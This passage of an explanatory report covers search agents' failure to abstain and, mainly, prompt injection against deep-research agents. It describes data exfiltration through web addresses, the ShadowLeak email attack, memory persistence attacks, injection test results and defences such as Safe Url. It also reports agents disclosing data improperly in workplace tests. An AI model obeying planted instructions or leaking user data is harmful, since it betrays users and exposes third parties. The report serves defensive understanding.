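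One likely cause is that web pages rarely indicate that something is unknown. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for the unanswerable questions did so. Instructions that encouraged abstention raised the abstention rate by about 10 to 13 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points. Xie and colleagues left changes to training for future work.

*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points to training as one cause. Search-R1, whose reward never gave credit for answering "unknown", abstained on fewer than 1% of unanswerable questions. Clear feedback from the search tool helped some models much more than others. When the tool returned an explanation instead of results, average abstention rose from 24.4% to 83.7% for two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, it rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, although a direct instruction raised it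 to 17.3%.

An agent can explain away evidence that a question makes no sense. In *HopRefusalBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 received a question that confused Isaac Newton with the singer of a pop hit. It soon found enough evidence to notice the mistake, but it continued for another 15,000 tokens and connected Newton to Olivia Newton-John.

Training a model to abstain more often could make it give up on questions it should answer. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the Salesforce and Qwen systems correctly rejected 80% and 72% of the 25 unanswerable questions, but got none of the 25 answerable ones right. OpenAI's product scored 28% on each set.

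## Hostile web pages, personal data and safety training

Besides making its own errors, a search agent can be manipulated by other people. A chatbot without web access takes in only its developer's instructions and whatever its user types or uploads, but a deep-research mode also reads dozens of pages by strangers, some of whom may want to change the report or obtain the user's private data. Its ability to gather scattered facts also makes it easier to build a profile of a private person.

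### How a web page can give orders

Suppose the bus manager's agent opens a bus heater company's website, and the page includes an instruction for AI models to recommend the company's product. This is a prompt injection, meaning text planted in a web page or file so that a model reading it will follow it as an instruction.

*Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) traces the problem to the way a model receives text. Instructions and reading material arrive as one sequence of tokens, and nothing marks any part as the developer's orders. Training can teach a model to give the user's request priority, but the model can't ignore every instruction on a page. For example, a state agency may tell readers on its page to use the corrected table instead of the original, and a good researcher will do so.

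In its February 2025 system card, OpenAI said these attacks could make an agent give a wrong answer, such as recommending the wrong product, or leak private data. An agent can leak data just by opening a page, because a web address can contain data. If an attack gets the agent to open an address that includes the school district's budget, the website's owner can read the budget in the server's log. The request can happen in the background, so the user may never notice it, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026).

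### OpenAI's first safeguards

OpenAI trained its first deep-research model on new examples meant to make it resist injected instructions, and reused safety data from its earlier o1 model. It also set limits that would still apply if an attack succeeded. The agent couldn't construct or visit arbitrary web addresses, and its Python tool had no internet connection.

OpenAI then tried five attacks on the launched model and on an internal version without the extra safety training. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and sample sizes.

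| Aim of the attack | Text, before | Text, after | Images, before | Images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with a phrase such as "hacked" | 8 of 198 (4.0%) | 0 of 197 | 3 of 32 (9.4%) | 0 of 39 |
| Answer with a phrase such as "access granted" | 6 of 192 (3.1%) | 0 of 196 | 3 of 28 (10.7%) | 0 of 32 |
| Put a random location in the answer | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 1 of 197 (0.5%) | 5 of 27 (18.5%) | 1 of 38 (2.6%) |
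| Recommend or advertise a website | 6 of 197 (3.0%) | 0 of 197 | 2 of 37 (5.4%) | 0 of 35 |
| Carry out an irrelevant translation | 3 of 199 (1.5%) | 0 of 198 | 5 of 37 (13.5%) | 0 of 37 |

In total, successful text attacks fell from 30 of 986 to 1 of 985, and successful image attacks fell from 18 of 161 to 1 of 181. These differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance, so the training evidently worked against these attacks.

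The image samples are too small to show how much risk remained. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that would still give such a result 5% of the time is

```
n = 35    p = 8.2%
n = 197   p = 1.5%
```

None of the 35 tests of image attacks meant to plant a recommendation succeeded, but with so few tests, the real success rate could still be as high as about 8%.

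A bigger weakness is that the attacks were simple. Most users would notice a report that consisted of the word "hacked". A real attacker would aim for something plausible and keep revising the attack until it worked. None of the five attacks tried to extract private data, so the table doesn't measure the second kind of harm. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than its tests.

### A leak through connected email

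OpenAI later let users connect deep research to their accounts, including Gmail and the programming site GitHub, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. In September 2025, the security company Radware (2025) announced it had found a way to steal data through the feature. The attack started with an email to the user, who didn't have to click on anything and would see no sign of the leak.

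Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June. OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), though Insurance Journal (2025) gives the date as 3 September. Radware's researchers said they had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, possibly the one discussed above. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails. In OpenAI's launch tests, only one of 985 text attacks had succeeded. The company now thinks the most effective attacks are more like the tricks people use on one another than like bare commands.

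Connecting a mailbox gives the agent access to data worth stealing and gives attackers another way to reach it, since anyone can send an email. OpenAI analyses such attacks in terms of a source, through which the attacker influences the agent, and a sink, an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For an agent with email and web access, the inbox is a source and the ability to open web pages is a sink. Connecting company files also increases the risk, because a leak could expose customers or colleagues who never used the product.

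Radware later found a second vulnerability involving connected apps and ChatGPT's memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next. An attacker could use the vulnerability to keep access over time. OpenAI patched it in December 2025, according to the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026).

### What read-only access and site limits prevent

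Deep research in ChatGPT has only read access to connected apps, so a successful attack can't make it send an email or delete a file in those apps. But read-only access doesn't prevent leaks, because an agent has to send requests to read the web, and even a search query could contain a confidential detail.

Limiting a run to chosen websites means that fewer strangers can get text to the agent. If the bus manager allows only state agencies, the agent never sees the heater company's page. But the limit would not keep out a hostile email in a connected mailbox, and some reputable sites let anyone add text. OpenAI notes that an early attack could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article.

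Lists of trusted sites are also a weak defence against leaks. Many legitimate sites can redirect visitors to other sites, so checking only the first address may miss the real destination. Strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. A separate program collects public web addresses without access to any user's conversations. An address in that collection is unlikely to contain the user's private data, so the agent can open it. For any other address, the agent has to try a different site or the user has to approve the request. The agent should be able to open the public address of the state's report on the bus trial, but not the same address with the district's budget attached.

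This protection, called Safe Url, covers searches and page visits in deep research. It may keep the agent from opening some useful pages, such as a new announcement or a page that a database creates for a single query. OpenAI also warns that the check doesn't guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy.

Some developers add a filter that tries to catch attacks before they reach the agent. OpenAI found that such filters usually miss more sophisticated attacks, because detecting one is about as hard as spotting a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. It recommends also limiting the damage an agent can do if it is fooled.

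### Newer models and stronger attacks

OpenAI says it trained an attacker model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections, then used those injections to train GPT-5.6. The company had already used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against its browser agent.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of attacks hidden in emails, pages, files and other material, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The failure rate fell to 0.21% for the next model, GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But OpenAI trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach and also used GPT-Red as the attacker in the test, so part of the gain may be resistance to that particular attacker.

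The security firm Gray Swan provides an outside check with a benchmark that estimates how often at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeds. The Decoder and VentureBeat report Claude's figures from Anthropic's system cards.

| Model | OpenAI's hidden attacks, per attempt | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | Anthropic's browser test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27.0% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% | – |
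| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 5.5% | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 2.0% | 0% |

The columns aren't comparable, partly because an attacker is more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, 15 attempts would give a 3.1% chance of at least one success. The Gray Swan figures for different companies' models may also reflect different settings.

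The browser results for Opus 4.8 suggest that the surrounding safeguards can matter more than the model's own resistance. When an attacker adapted to the model's responses, nearly a third of the attacks succeeded against the model alone with reasoning turned on, but the safeguards stopped almost all of them.

These tests cover agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer or browser. None covers a deep-research mode, and OpenAI doesn't name the model its deep-research mode now uses. OpenAI has also retired two older tests that were closer to deep research, one for connected apps and one for search, because recent models had nearly perfect scores. VentureBeat notes that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on the connected-apps test, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4.

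Researchers disagree about how worrying the remaining risk is. Dziemian (2026), of Gray Swan, describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Every model was vulnerable to attacks designed to escape the user's notice. But Willison (2026) describes another challenge in which 6,000 attempts by email failed to get a secret out of an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6. Willison thinks the companies' training has made these attacks much harder.

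Both results are believable, because the assistant in the email challenge had explicit rules about the secret it was guarding, while the contest covered many models and far more attempts. Even a low success rate could be worthwhile for an attacker whose page reaches thousands of agents. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (reported in Fortune, 2025).

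An agent can also expose data without following a planted command. OpenAI tested for this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-6 Astra disclosed data improperly in 4.5% of tests, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although both models were instructed to ask the user before risky actions. OpenAI designed the tests to cause mistakes, so rates in ordinary use should be lower.

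### Pages written to be recommended

Many people who want to influence a report are selling something. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, compares hidden prompt injections with white text on a white background, an old trick for raising a page's position in search results. Software can read the text even though visitors don't see it.

In OpenAI's launch tests, planted recommendations no longer worked after the safety training. But a seller can influence the agent without planting an instruction. For example, the heater company could publish a comparison of "the ten best bus heaters" that ranks its own product first. Resistance to prompt injection wouldn't help, because the page contains no command. The agent would have to recognise that the source is biased, and FutureSearch's criticism suggests that OpenAI's tool was poor at this in 2025.

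Experiments on how agents use evidence give the best measurements of what such a seller might gain. Xiao and Yu's test of the order of search results suggests that a high ranking could help a seller even if the agent reads other pages, though the effect could be much smaller in a full research run.

Repetition may also help the seller, because Zhan and colleagues found a preference for information that appears in many passages. A company could get the same claim onto a dozen websites. The bus manager might then see several citations for the heater's performance that all go back to one press release.

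### Profiles of private people

The threat to personal data can come from the user. One website may give a person's employer, another their running club and a third the names of their relatives. Each fact reveals little on its own, but together they can give a surprisingly full picture of the person's life. Finding and combining such facts by hand takes patience, but a deep-research mode does it automatically.

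In OpenAI's tests, the first version of its deep-research agent correctly answered 86% of PersonQA, a set of questions about people, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. At least some of the questions concern well-known people, so the result doesn't measure how well the agent can profile a private person.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for private information, such as a private person's home address, even when the information is available online. For deep research, the company updated its rules on personal data, wrote new training examples and tests, and added a blocklist and monitoring for abuse. The table compares the launched model with a version that OpenAI calls "rails free".

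| Test cases | "Rails free" version | Launched model |
|---|---|---|
| 55 written by hand | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 200 generated by a model or other software | 0.78 | 0.98 |

If each case is a simple pass or fail, the launched model failed about two of the 55 handwritten cases and four of the 200 others. OpenAI doesn't explain what counted as a failure. A single score can't distinguish revealing someone's address from refusing a reasonable question about a senator's voting record, though the first would be far more serious. The scores also don't show how the model would respond to a user who might split a request into harmless-looking parts.

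OpenAI also filters its training data to reduce personal information. This helps less with a search agent, which can look a person up even if the model learned nothing about them in training. The person being looked up can't rely on the product's controls either, because the user chooses the websites and approves the plan. Someone who runs an open search agent on their own computer can avoid OpenAI's blocklist and monitoring.
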